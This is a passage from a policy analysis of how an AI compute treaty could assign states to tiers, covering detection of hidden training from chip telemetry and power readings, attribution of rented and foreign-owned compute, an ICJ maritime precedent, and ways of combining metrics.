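Four studies from 2026 tested whether a computer program can detect the difference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and the data traffic in and out of the chip. The readings came from 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. The classifier distinguished training from all other work with 98.2% accuracy, and it misclassified about 3% of the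 other work as training. Its accuracy stayed above 90% when it was trained on one model of data-center GPU and tested on another.

This method takes few extra resources because the readings already exist, and it preserves privacy because they contain no code or data. But the operator controls the software that reports them, so the chips would need hardware that protects the readings from tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that hardware-backed reports would give more confidence that the data come from the right chips, and that network switches could also supply measurements.

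An inspector who uses their own sensor does not have to trust the operator's readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. The method requires physical access to the chips and probably a continuous presence on site.

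Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also measured one H200, but gave the detector examples of permitted work only. The detector flagged whatever looked different, including at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Inspectors would first need temporary access to the operator's chips to record the permitted work.

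A meter on a whole facility's power supply would be the least intrusive of these instruments. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested this on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In their tests, a meter taking at least two readings a second caught at least 96% of training runs that nobody was trying to hide, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows.

| Method | Tested on | Result | Access needed |
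|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in chip readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | nine Nvidia GPU models | 98.2% accuracy | tamper-proof readings from the chips |
| Power probe with examples of each use (Gargiulo and Kulp) | one H200 | 97% accuracy | a probe at the chip, probably with staff on site |
| Power probe with examples of permitted use (Kimpson) | one H200 | at least 99.9% of training windows | a probe at the chip, and a supervised recording session |
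| Facility power meter (Kimpson and colleagues) | simulation | at least 96% of unconcealed training | a secure meter on the site's power supply |

These results are better than researchers expected two years earlier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* said in 2024 that classifying work by power use would likely be difficult against a well-resourced state, though perhaps feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Kimpson's result supports the idea that temporary access helps a great deal.

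These methods are still far from what a treaty needs. None of the tests measured a real cluster of thousands of chips, and none covered accelerators from Google, Amazon or Huawei. Disguise lowered the accuracy of the classifiers that learned from examples of training, and lowered it a lot in the hardest cases. Kimpson's method handled disguise better, but only when the recordings of permitted work were complete and genuine. The facility meter detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other machines with a similar cycle can set it off.

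False alarms would also add up. If each chip produced one every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. The agency would have to look for alarms on many chips at once, which is reasonable because a frontier run uses thousands. For the facility meter, a 1% rate means about three false alarms a day at each site. Kimpson and colleagues reduce the problem by combining a whole day's readings.

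For tier placement, access is an even bigger obstacle than accuracy. All four methods need equipment inside the state's data centers or on their power supply, so a state that belongs in the lightest tier would have to accept this equipment just to prove that it belongs there. Grid data obtained from outside would reveal much less. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) finds that modelled power demand varies more over a typical day at inference sites than at training sites. But even the modelled inference site averaged 92% of its peak power, and the data were synthetic.

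### Placing states by actual use or by potential

The argument for actual use is that commercial hosting would otherwise attract inspections meant for frontier developers. Malaysia's Nusajaya site, for instance, is very large, but no Malaysian developer is known to have done a frontier-scale training run. If the site mainly serves customers, placing Malaysia in the heaviest tier would burden the country and reveal little about frontier development.

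*Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly argues that export controls on whole countries also block harmless uses, while checks on how buyers use their chips could protect national security and still let companies sell more. It warns that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power.

Supporters of assigning states to tiers by potential reply that a state can truthfully declare that it only runs inference and later decide to train. This matters more if the state can switch quickly, but no public study appears to have measured how long a large inference site needs to start training.

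The best evidence that a large data center can change users quickly is a rental deal between xAI and Anthropic. At the end of 2025, xAI was using its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, which is larger than any known site in China. By May 2026, it had agreed to rent the entire site, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. The deal is weaker evidence about changes of purpose, because both companies train models and serve customers.

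Several obstacles could slow a switch from inference to training. Developers do not always control the chips that run their models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic may be unable to redirect to research the compute that cloud partners use to serve their models. Long-term contracts tie up other chips, and a site with weak links between its servers would need a better network. However, a government could override the contracts and pay for the network.

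Lost income would not stop a determined state either. At $2 per H100-hour, roughly the market price in 2024, taking 100,000 H100s away from customers for 100 days (2,400 hours) costs 100,000 × 2,400 × $2 = $480 million. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes opponents who can spend far more than that.

The choice between actual use and potential matters less if the agency can quickly detect a switch from inference to frontier development. A state with 100,000 H100s could match the estimated compute of GPT-5 in about 19 days, and an agency that relies on yearly declarations would learn of the switch long after that. A reliable power meter could warn the agency on the first day, leaving more than two weeks to respond. Placing states by actual use is therefore defensible where monitoring is continuous and dependable. Today's instruments do not meet that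 standard, so potential is the safer basis for now.

### Inference as a source of capability

Both positions assume that serving a model is less important than training one. Another view is that inference at a large enough scale is itself a frontier capability, since developers use it to improve their next models and to get better results from existing ones.

Developers use some inference to produce training data. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task are inference, and they can take most of the computation, as in the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero. Denain and Wu assume that chips achieve only 5 to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35% in pre-training, because so much of the work is inference. A classifier might mistake these attempts for commercial service.

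Inference can also run AI agents, programs that carry out research or engineering tasks over many steps. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. At 10% of their peak 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, enough for some 50 million tokens a second, or a million agents each writing 50 tokens a second. The same chips could write 15 trillion tokens, as much text as the training example in the previous section used, in about three and a half days. Reading long documents would reduce the number of agents and slow the writing, and much of the text might be useless for training.

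The number of agents that a state can run is growing faster than its computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for agent inference grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore supported about 1.8 times as much work by agents as a year before, an improvement that a threshold in H100e would not measure.

Finally, reasoning models give better answers when they compute for longer. A state with many chips can let a model work on a difficult problem for hours, or generate hundreds of solutions and choose the best, more often than a state with the same model and few chips.

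All of these advantages depend on having a good model. A country that hosts servers for a foreign company may have no access to the model on them, so its government could not simply use that model for weapons research. But the government could download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters. Epoch AI describes DeepSeek's models as not too far behind the leading ones in quality. A host country with 100,000 H100e could therefore run a very large number of fairly capable agents without training a model.

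Verification researchers have partly accepted this view. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on pre-training but says agreements may later have to cover inference or post-training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* already covers any use of thousands of AI chips over several months, including mass deployment of finished models.

If large-scale inference counts toward a state's tier, an agency has less reason to separate it from training. The agency might still exclude chips that rank advertisements or recommend videos, but it could hardly distinguish a research agent from a customer's chatbot by power use, because both run inference.

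### Two states with equal totals

Suppose State A and State B each have 200,000 H100e, and the top tier starts at 100,000. State A is a commercial host that uses 120,000 H100e to run language models for customers, 60,000 for recommendation systems and 20,000 for research. State B has a frontier developer that uses 160,000 for research and training and 40,000 to serve customers. The table shows the results under three counting rules.

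| What the rule counts | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| All chips | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Research and training | 20,000 | 160,000 |
| Research, training and language-model inference | 140,000 | 200,000 |

State A avoids the top tier only under the rule that counts research and training. If that rule applied, State A could move 100,000 H100e from serving customers to training and, within 100 days, use about five times the estimated compute of GPT-5. During that time, it would be under inspections designed for a state with almost no frontier development.

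State B is still more capable than State A, even with the same chips, because its developers know from years of experiments which methods work at large scale. Counting all chips therefore overstates State A's capacity for frontier AI, while counting only the chips used for research and training understates it.

A treaty could start from a state's total compute and subtract whatever the state can show is unsuitable for large training runs. If inspectors confirmed that 120,000 of State A's H100e were on inference-only chips or behind strict network limits, its count would fall to 80,000 and it would leave the top tier. State A could decide whether the lower tier was worth admitting inspectors to some of its sites. Chips suitable for large training runs would still count, even if they were serving customers on the day of a visit.

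This discount makes sense for a treaty that aims to control who trains frontier models. If the parties are equally worried about what a state could do with a million agents, the 120,000 H100e should stay in the count.

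## Deciding which state the compute belongs to

A treaty's attribution rule can count a chip toward the state where it is located (territory), the home state of the company that owns it (owner's nationality) or the home state of the company that uses it (user's nationality). A rule based on owners or users also needs a definition of "home state". The American export rule of November 2026 is based on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese firm counts as Chinese.

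### Three cases

The rules assign compute to the same state when a company runs its own chips in its home country, as Google does in Nebraska, but to different states when a data center involves more than one country.

| Case | By territory | By owner | By user |
|---|---|---|---|
| An American company's data center in Malaysia | Malaysia | United States | United States, or its customers' home states |
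| Stargate UAE, built in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI | United Arab Emirates | unclear | United States |
| ByteDance's use of an Oracle cluster in Johor | Malaysia | United States, if Oracle owns the chips | China |

The first case is common. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that the giant US cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Counting these sites by territory overstates what the host could do on its own. Malaysia could seize a data center, but it has no developer known to have trained a frontier model, and it would probably lose the help of the owner's engineers. Counting none of this compute for Malaysia would understate what it could do, since it would still hold the chips after a seizure.

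Compute in Abu Dhabi is easy to assign by territory or by user, but not by owner. Epoch AI's table of clusters lists OpenAI's Stargate venture as the owner of the second phase of Stargate UAE, but the official announcement of the wider campus says the Emirati company G42 will build it and operate it with several American companies. The choice of metric greatly affects the Emirates' total because the country has so few other sites. A full year's quota under the 2025 chip agreement would add about 1.25 million H100e to that total by territory, but only about 250,000 by user, because the rest is for American companies.

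The third case matters most for a treaty on frontier AI, because the user is a developer. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Those chips would not count toward China under either a territory rule or an ownership rule.

American export policy has already combined territory, owner and user as criteria. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 capped imports by territory, but Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) explains that countries could get around the cap by working with cloud companies that Washington had vetted. A data center in Kuala Lumpur would have counted against Malaysia's cap if a local firm owned it, but not if a vetted American firm did. The November 2026 rule uses all three criteria, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU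 Remote Access* (2026). Its licence requirement for Malaysia depends on territory, its exemption for companies with American headquarters depends on the owner, and its worldwide limit on serving Chinese customers depends on the user.

### Shares by owner and by location

The United States' lead over China looks larger when compute is assigned by owner than by location. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or about 1.1 million of some 20 million H100e, not counting smuggled chips. According to Epoch AI's catalogue of clusters, the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance in May 2025, and China hosted 15%.

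Epoch AI thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China, and few foreign companies are known to keep AI chips there. Most of the difference between the 15% figure for compute in Chinese territory and the 5% figure for compute owned by Chinese companies therefore seems to come from how the two figures were produced.

The difference in units probably explains the largest part of the gap. Three-quarters is five times 15%, which is close to the ratio of 4.8 that the catalogue gave for 16-bit speed in March 2025 and well below the 7.7 it gave for H100e. The 15% is therefore probably a share of 16-bit speed, while the ownership figure is in H100e. Using the H100e ratio of 7.7, China's share by location would be about 10%.

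Differences in coverage explain most of the remaining gap. The ownership figure omits smuggled chips and chips from the smaller Chinese designers. ChinaTalk's estimates, which include both, add up to about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world total. In the catalogue, the missing TPUs make China's share too high, while the missing H20s make it too low.

The effect of the dates is harder to judge. At a growth rate of 3.3 times a year, world capacity roughly doubled between May and December 2025. If China had acquired no chips in that time, its share would have halved, but it was buying Huawei chips and smuggled chips throughout. Epoch AI's later estimate from customs data again puts China's share at about 10%, which suggests the share did not fall far.

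Counting China's compute by territory or by ownership gives nearly the same result when both figures cover the same chips in the same unit. The American shares, 71% for the five companies and 72% by territory, cannot be compared this way because they cover different sets of chips.

### Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad

Attributing compute by user would raise China's total, but nobody knows by how much. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts the rented compute between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower figure adds up the rentals that journalists and companies have reported, while the upper figure is all the compute that anyone could rent. To get the upper figure, King starts with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies without a cloud business leaves 16 million, and subtracting compute reserved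 for American frontier developers leaves 11 million. A closer look at the owners that Epoch AI could not name lowers the figure to 9 million.

China could rent 9 million H100e only if every other customer in the world rented none, so King thinks the true figure is probably around 670,000, if the reports are accurate. But this lower figure omits any unreported rentals.

ChinaTalk assigned a range to each known project, such as the Johor cluster that ByteDance uses, and multiplied the result by a factor to allow for unreported rentals. Its central estimate is about 1.03 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The multiplier is a guess, so the two estimates agree about as well as one could expect.

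| How China's compute is counted | H100e, around the end of 2025 | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| By owner, without smuggled chips | 1.1 million | just over 5% |
| By owner, with smuggled chips and smaller Chinese designers | 1.8 million | 9% |
| By territory | about 2 million | 10% |
| By user, with 0.67 to 1.03 million rented abroad | 2.5 to 2.8 million | 12 to 14% |

The rented chips are also better than most of those in China. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. These provide about 37,500 H100e of compute, as much as 250,000 of the slowed-down H20s that Nvidia sold in China.

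During a training run, the chips exchange their intermediate results inside the data center, and only the instructions, the training data and the finished model have to travel between the data center and China. The delay in sending data over that distance, which ChinaTalk cites, is therefore not a convincing reason to doubt that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs. A reader of ChinaTalk's article made the same objection and suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are the greater obstacle. The training that the Carnegie Endowment reports is better evidence than either argument.

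Some rental contracts run for years. The Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese customers have reserved much of the planned Southeast Asian capacity for five to seven years. A developer with such a contract controls the chips for much of their working life, so treating it as a short-term customer would understate what it can do.

### What outsiders can check

Location is the easiest of the three to verify, by satellite or inspection. It also changes slowly, since moving a hundred thousand chips requires trucks and a new building with power.

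Establishing who owns compute depends on documents. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies without strict legal criteria, and notes that a developer may share a data center with outside investors through a joint venture or a company set up for the purpose. Leases can also complicate ownership. The table of clusters describes a plan for the Stargate site in Abilene under which Oracle would lease the cluster and sublease it to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. All of these companies are American, so the chain doesn't affect a national total, but with a similar chain through four countries, there could be disagreement about who owned the cluster.

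A treaty could decide a data center's nationality with an ownership test already used in US export controls. Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* describes a 2025 rule from BIS, the American export-control office, that extended restrictions to any foreign company in which restricted parties together own 50% or more, directly or through other companies. Three restricted firms with 20% each would be enough. However, an owner could avoid the test by selling down to 49%, and a data center with investors from five countries might have no majority owner.

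Use is the hardest to check, because it is mainly the cloud company that knows who its customers are. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. The American government may not know either. CNAS (2026) pointed out in June that cloud companies had no binding duty to verify their customers or share what they knew with the authorities.

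The November 2026 rule should produce better records. According to National Law Review, it now requires chip exporters to keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them directly or indirectly. The rule also covers customers who rent through an intermediary. These records will go to exporters and the US government, not to an international agency, and they concern only chips under American jurisdiction.

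The rule was not designed to produce a national total either. Its threshold, about 750 H100s, applies to a single data center or a linked group. A Chinese developer that rented 700 H100s in each of fifty unconnected data centers would apparently stay below the threshold while renting 35,000 in total. A tier metric based on use would have to add up every rental by a state's companies, from every provider.

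The history of the rule also shows why a treaty has to define use explicitly. In 2023, BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, without saying whether this covered renting out computing time. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations. BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording covered rentals all along, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). In the meantime, companies had built data centers across Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers. Rival governments will interpret a treaty differently if it leaves use undefined, since even one government can read its own rule in two ways.

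### Who could consent to an inspection

Whichever rule decides the tiers, foreign inspectors can enter a data center only if the state where it stands lets them in. In the Johor case, the United States could order Oracle to hand over its records of how many chips ByteDance used and when, and China could order ByteDance to explain what it had trained, but both would need Malaysia's permission to send inspectors into the building.

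Attribution by territory therefore has a practical advantage, because the state placed in a tier is also the one that can carry out that tier's obligations. With attribution by user, the rented chips in Johor might raise China into a tier that requires inspections. Even if China agreed to every inspection, its agreement would not give inspectors access to those chips, which are in Malaysia. If Malaysia had not joined the treaty, nobody could oblige it to help.

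Attribution by owner falls in between. A parent company can usually instruct a foreign subsidiary to keep logs or install sensors, so the owner's government can obtain a good deal of evidence remotely. It can also set conditions on chip sales. The draft US export rule of early 2026 would have made inspections by US officials a possible condition of large purchases. The host government would still have to allow these visits, but a country that wants the chips has a strong reason to do so.

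### The ships of Liberia and Panama

The International Court of Justice considered a similar problem in 1960. The Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), now the International Maritime Organization, had a safety committee of fourteen states, and its founding convention required at least eight of them to be "the largest ship-owning nations". When members elected the committee in January 1959, they had a list of national fleets based on Lloyd's Register, the standard record of merchant ships. Liberia ranked third and Panama eighth, mainly because foreign shipowners registered their vessels there. The members rejected Liberia by 14 votes to 11 and Panama by 14 to 9, and elected the states ranked ninth and tenth instead.

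The question before the court was partly one of attribution. Liberia and Panama argued that a ship belongs to the state that registers it. Several European governments replied that it had to belong to that state's nationals. Norway proposed a formula:

counted fleet = ships under the state's flag − those that foreigners own + ships that its nationals own under other flags

Suppose a country hosts 600,000 H100e, of which foreigners own 500,000, and its own companies have another 20,000 abroad. Applied to compute, the formula would assign the country 600,000 − 500,000 + 20,000 = 120,000 H100e. The formula starts with what is located in the country but ends with what the country's companies own, and it counts each ship or chip only once.

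In *Constitution of the Maritime Safety Committee of the Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization* (1960), the International Court of Justice decided by nine votes to five that the members had not set up the committee as the convention required. The court held that "shall be" was an order, so the members had to identify the eight largest states and could not reject one for having too little interest in safety. The court reasoned that "elected" did not imply a free choice, because it had replaced "selected" without discussion in the last days of drafting.

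The judges then held that the size of a fleet meant its registered tonnage. Other parts of the convention already used registered tonnage, including the condition for its entry into force and the division of the organisation's costs. Earlier treaties on safety at sea also treated a ship as belonging to the state that registered it. The nationality of shareholders would be difficult to establish and measure, whereas registered tonnage was "practical, certain and capable of easy application". The judges also pointed out that the committee needed the cooperation of the states with jurisdiction over the ships.

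Two of the five judges in the minority explained their votes. Klaestad (1960), in *Dissenting Opinion of President Klaestad*, read the convention as requiring a state to meet two separate conditions, an important interest in maritime safety and a large fleet. Moreno Quintana, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Moreno Quintana*, considered a state's contribution to safety the principal rule and the rule on large fleets subordinate to it. He argued that a power to elect is incompatible with a duty to name particular countries. On either view, the members could have considered what a state was able to contribute, not just its tonnage.

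The court's practical argument applies well to compute. Malaysia resembles Liberia in hosting assets that foreigners own, and location, like registration, is far easier to establish than investors' nationality. The point about jurisdiction also applies, since only the host can admit inspectors.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Nobody disputed the figures in Lloyd's Register, but no comparable register of AI chips exists. The judges were interpreting words that states had already agreed on, while the drafters of a compute treaty can choose their own. Liberia wanted to be counted because a high rank brought a seat. A high tier brings inspections, so host countries would probably take the opposite position and argue for attribution by owner or user.

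The largest difference is purpose. The committee's job was to recommend safety rules, so it needed the states that could enforce them on ships. A tier metric is meant to show which states could develop frontier AI, and a state that hosts compute may have as little ability to do that as Liberia had to run a shipping line.

### Counting the same chips for two states

A treaty could avoid choosing between the host and the user by counting rented chips toward both. Suppose the top tier starts at 100,000 H100e. State C has 80,000 at home and rents another 80,000 in State D, which has 30,000 of its own. State C would then have 160,000 and State D 110,000, which puts both in the top tier.

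| Attribution | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|
| By territory | 80,000, lower tier | 110,000, top tier |
| By user | 160,000, top tier | 30,000, lower tier |
| Both | 160,000, top tier | 110,000, top tier |

The argument for double counting is that each state has real control over the chips. State C can train models on them today, and State D could seize them. Counting by territory alone would also let State C easily stay in the lower tier by renting abroad the compute that would put it over the threshold at home. BIS (2026) gives a similar reason for its new rule, which is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions.

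One objection is that national totals would add up to more than the world has. This would slightly distort a threshold set as a share of world compute. If only Chinese rentals of about a million H100e were counted twice, the sum would be 21 million instead of 20 million, and a 1% threshold would rise from 200,000 to 210,000. Data centers that American companies run abroad for their own use would add more double counting. The parties could avoid the problem by taking the world total from chip production. They would need a register with one entry per chip anyway, to compare chips made with chips found, and it could list each chip's location, owner and user.

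A more serious objection is that this is unfair to the host. The two states cannot both use the 80,000 chips at the same time, yet State D would face the heaviest obligations because of a foreign customer. It might refuse to sign or to host. Some of that burden is unavoidable, because inspectors who want to see State C's rented chips have to go to State D whatever tier it is in. But State D could reasonably object to the measures that apply to a whole country, such as short-notice visits to suspect sites and access to electricity records.

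The treaty could separate these obligations. The rented chips would count in full toward State C's tier. State D would admit inspectors to the data center housing the chips and report any change of customer, but it would accept the country-wide measures only if its own 30,000 H100e, or chips it had taken over, passed the threshold. This arrangement would depend on the cloud company reporting its customers honestly. If it did not, the agency could count the chips toward State D, where they are located, until someone showed who was using them.

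## Placing states under each metric and combining metrics

Most public figures on compute show where the hardware is, so compute here counts toward the state that hosts it, except for training runs, which count toward the developer's home state. The three tiers are illustrative, and no government has proposed them. A state moves from the light tier to the middle tier at 100,000 accelerators, 100,000 H100e, 100 MW of IT power for AI, a largest cluster of 100,000 H100e or a largest training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The top tier starts at ten times each of these values.

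### Five states under five metrics

| | Accelerators | Computing speed (H100e) | IT power for AI | Largest cluster (H100e) | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | location | location | location | location | developer's home state |
| United States | **top**: 14.3 million, projected for end of 2025 | **top**: 9–12 million running, end of 2025 | **top**: over 7 GW, early 2026 | **top**: 1,475,000, November 2026 | **top**: 5 × 10²⁶, September 2026 |
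| China | **top**: 4.8 million acquired by end of 2025 | **top**: about 2 million, end of 2025 | **top**: just over 1 GW, early 2026 | **middle**: 123,000, November 2026 | **middle**: 3.6 × 10²⁵, mid-2025 |
| France | **gap** | **gap**: under 500,000 for the whole EU, March 2025 | **gap**: one site of 44 MW, 2026 | **light**: about 45,000, 2026 | **middle**: 2.1 × 10²⁵, mid-2025 |
| United Arab Emirates | **gap**: about 100,000 if Stargate UAE is open | **gap**: 253,000 if it is open | **gap**: 200 MW if it is open | **light**, or **middle** with 253,000 if it is open, December 2026 | **light**: none known above 10²⁵, mid-2025 |
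| Malaysia | **middle**: 130,000–250,000, 2026 | **middle**: 282,000–584,000, 2026 | **middle**: 240–473 MW, 2026 | **middle**: 282,000–584,000, 2026 | **light**: none known above 10²⁵, mid-2025 |

"Gap" means there is no national figure, and anything listed after it covers only part of the country or a larger region. Malaysia's hardware figures all come from the Nusajaya site, so its national totals are higher. The upper end of each range includes the four buildings that Epoch AI assumes opened in October. The chip counts for Malaysia and the Emirates assume about 2.5 H100e for each of Nvidia's newest chips.

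The United States is in the top tier on every metric, but only narrowly on cluster size. If the networks at Colossus 2 are separate, its largest documented cluster has about 278,000 H100e, which is in the middle tier. The next-largest site, OpenAI's in Abilene, has 1,019,000 H100e according to Epoch AI, 2% over the top-tier threshold. It may also consist of several clusters.

China is in the top tier by chips, speed and power, but in the middle tier by cluster size and training run, because its largest known site holds only about 6% of its compute. Four known sites (Bayin Ulanqab, Wuhu, Horinger and Zhangbei) already have 757 MW between them, so its placement by power is more secure than it looks at just over 1 GW. Its power total would be much higher if the treaty counted every data center. *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* (Raymond, 2026) puts the country's installed capacity at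 about 40 GW, up from 32 GW at the end of 2025. China's AI chips need roughly 3% of the 40 GW.

France is in the light tier by cluster size but in the middle tier by training run, because Mistral has trained a large model. Its tier by computing speed may depend on an American company, Microsoft. w.media's *The French commitment*, an article in the data-center trade press, reports that Microsoft planned capacity for 25,000 of the latest GPUs in France by the end of 2025. At 2.5 H100e each, these would add about 63,000 H100e to Mistral's 45,000, and the total of 108,000 would put France in the middle tier. If the GPUs are H100s, the total would be only 70,000, too few for the middle tier.

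Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy, argues that Europe's 4.8% of world compute would be enough to work near the frontier if it were concentrated in a few facilities. But it says Europe is even further behind in the size of its individual data centers than in total compute.

The Emirates' tier depends on the date. Opening Stargate UAE would move the country to the middle tier by speed, power and cluster size, and leave it almost exactly on the threshold by chips. Epoch AI projects 2.02 million H100e and 1,000 MW at the site by January 2028, enough for the top tier. It also thinks G42 probably owns the chips, so they would count for the Emirates if chips are assigned by owner and for the United States if they are assigned by user.

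Malaysia is in the middle tier on every hardware metric but in the light tier by training run, because it hosts large data centers but has no known frontier developer. It would also be in the light tier by cluster size if each of Nusajaya's newest buildings is a separate cluster of about 75,000 H100e. If the threshold for the top tier were a cluster of 500,000 H100e, Malaysia could be in that tier while China stayed in the middle one.

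Two sites show how much of this comes from the metric itself. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates that Alibaba's site in Zhangbei, northern China, has 32,000 H100e. CoreWeave's site in Dalton, Georgia, has the same computing speed, according to Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's database.

| | Zhangbei | Dalton |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 213,211 (H20) | 12,750 (B300) |
| IT power | 169 MW | 28 MW |
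| Computing speed | 32,000 H100e | 32,000 H100e |

A country with only the Zhangbei site would be in the middle tier by chips and by power. One with only the Dalton site could train just as large a model but would be in the light tier on every hardware metric.

### How the metrics do on the three tests

The scores below assume that no register of chips exists yet and that inspectors have not visited the state.

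| Metric | Can outsiders estimate it? | Is it hard to misreport? | Does it track frontier capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | **Poor**: sales data show which company bought chips, but seldom which country they are in | **Fair**: factory records limit the world total, but smuggled chips are missing from national ones | **Poor**: an A100 counts as much as a B200 |
| Computing speed | **Fair**: customs data separate the United States and China, but not smaller holders | **Fair**: it has the weaknesses of a chip count, and states can dispute the precision | **Good**: it limits what a state could train, though it leaves out memory and networks |
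| IT power for AI | **Good**: cooling equipment is visible at sites above about 10 MW | **Fair**: large sites are hard to hide, but many small ones are not | **Poor**: a megawatt supports 190 H100e at Zhangbei and 1,184 at Colossus 2 |
| Largest cluster | **Fair**: the largest sites are easy to find, but their networks are invisible from outside | **Poor**: an operator can split a campus in two | **Fair**: large clusters make training easier, but developers can increasingly link sites |
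| Largest training run | **Poor**: developers publish little about their largest models | **Poor**: a secret run looks like commercial work from outside | **Fair**: it proves past ability, but only after the run |

Some of these scores would change once a treaty was working. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the parties track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. States would then find it much harder to misreport their chip counts or total computing speed. A state's largest training run would remain hard to check, because tracking a chip does not show what it computes.

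Computing speed is the only metric that does well on capability, and power is the only one that outsiders can estimate well. Combining metrics could therefore provide both strengths, but it can also combine their faults. The table applies four rules to the five states, assuming that Stargate UAE is open and each campus is one cluster.

| Rule | United States | China | France | Emirates | Malaysia | Misplacement it reduces | Misplacement it increases |
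|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one metric over its threshold | top | top | middle | middle | middle | too low | too high |
| All metrics over their thresholds | top | middle | light | light | light | too high | too low |
| Weighted index, equal weights | top | middle | unknown | light or middle | light or middle | either, when one estimate is wrong | either, depending on the weights |
| Power trigger, declaration and chip count | top | top | light or middle | middle | middle | too high, compared with power alone | too low, if sites stay hidden |

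### Requiring one metric or all of them

If exceeding the threshold on one metric is enough to raise a state's tier, a state that wants a lower tier has to get below the threshold on all five. Splitting a campus would not help China, because its total computing speed would still put it in the top tier. The rule also works when some figures are missing. France is in the middle tier because of Mistral's training run, although nobody has counted the country's chips.

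The disadvantage is that one bad estimate can also raise a state's tier. If a state is below all five thresholds and each estimate has a 5% chance of wrongly showing it above, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The true figure is probably lower because the errors are correlated. Analysts often calculate speed from power, so an error in the power estimate carries over to the speed estimate. But a state with only the Zhangbei site would be in the middle tier even if every estimate were exact.

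Requiring a state to exceed every threshold has the opposite effect. On the same assumptions, a state that is actually above all five has a 23% chance of being placed too low. It can also leave a tier by reducing only the metric that is easiest to reduce. Malaysia would stay in the light tier, even with as much as 584,000 H100e at one site, until a Malaysian developer completed a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

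Missing figures are a bigger problem under this rule. If the agency treats an unknown value as below the threshold, it rewards secrecy about training runs, but if it treats the value as above the threshold, it in effect ignores that metric.

A possible compromise is to require a state to exceed the thresholds for any two metrics. If each of five estimates has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two are wrong is only about 2%. However, chips, speed and power measure much the same hardware, so two of them are not separate evidence. The Zhangbei site alone would still put a country in the middle tier, because it exceeds the thresholds for both chips and power. A better version would require a state to exceed one threshold for total compute and another for either cluster size or training, though Malaysia could then avoid the middle tier if its buildings had separate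 networks.

### Weighted indexes and the International Labour Organization

An index lets a high value on one metric make up for a low value on another. A simple version compares each value *x* with the threshold for the middle tier, *T*, and takes a weighted average of the logarithms:

*I* = *w*₁ log₁₀(*x*₁/*T*₁) + … + *w*₅ log₁₀(*x*₅/*T*₅)

The weights *w* add up to 1. Because each top-tier threshold is ten times the middle-tier one, a state enters the middle tier at *I* = 0 and the top tier at *I* = 1. Without the logarithms, the largest values would outweigh all the others.

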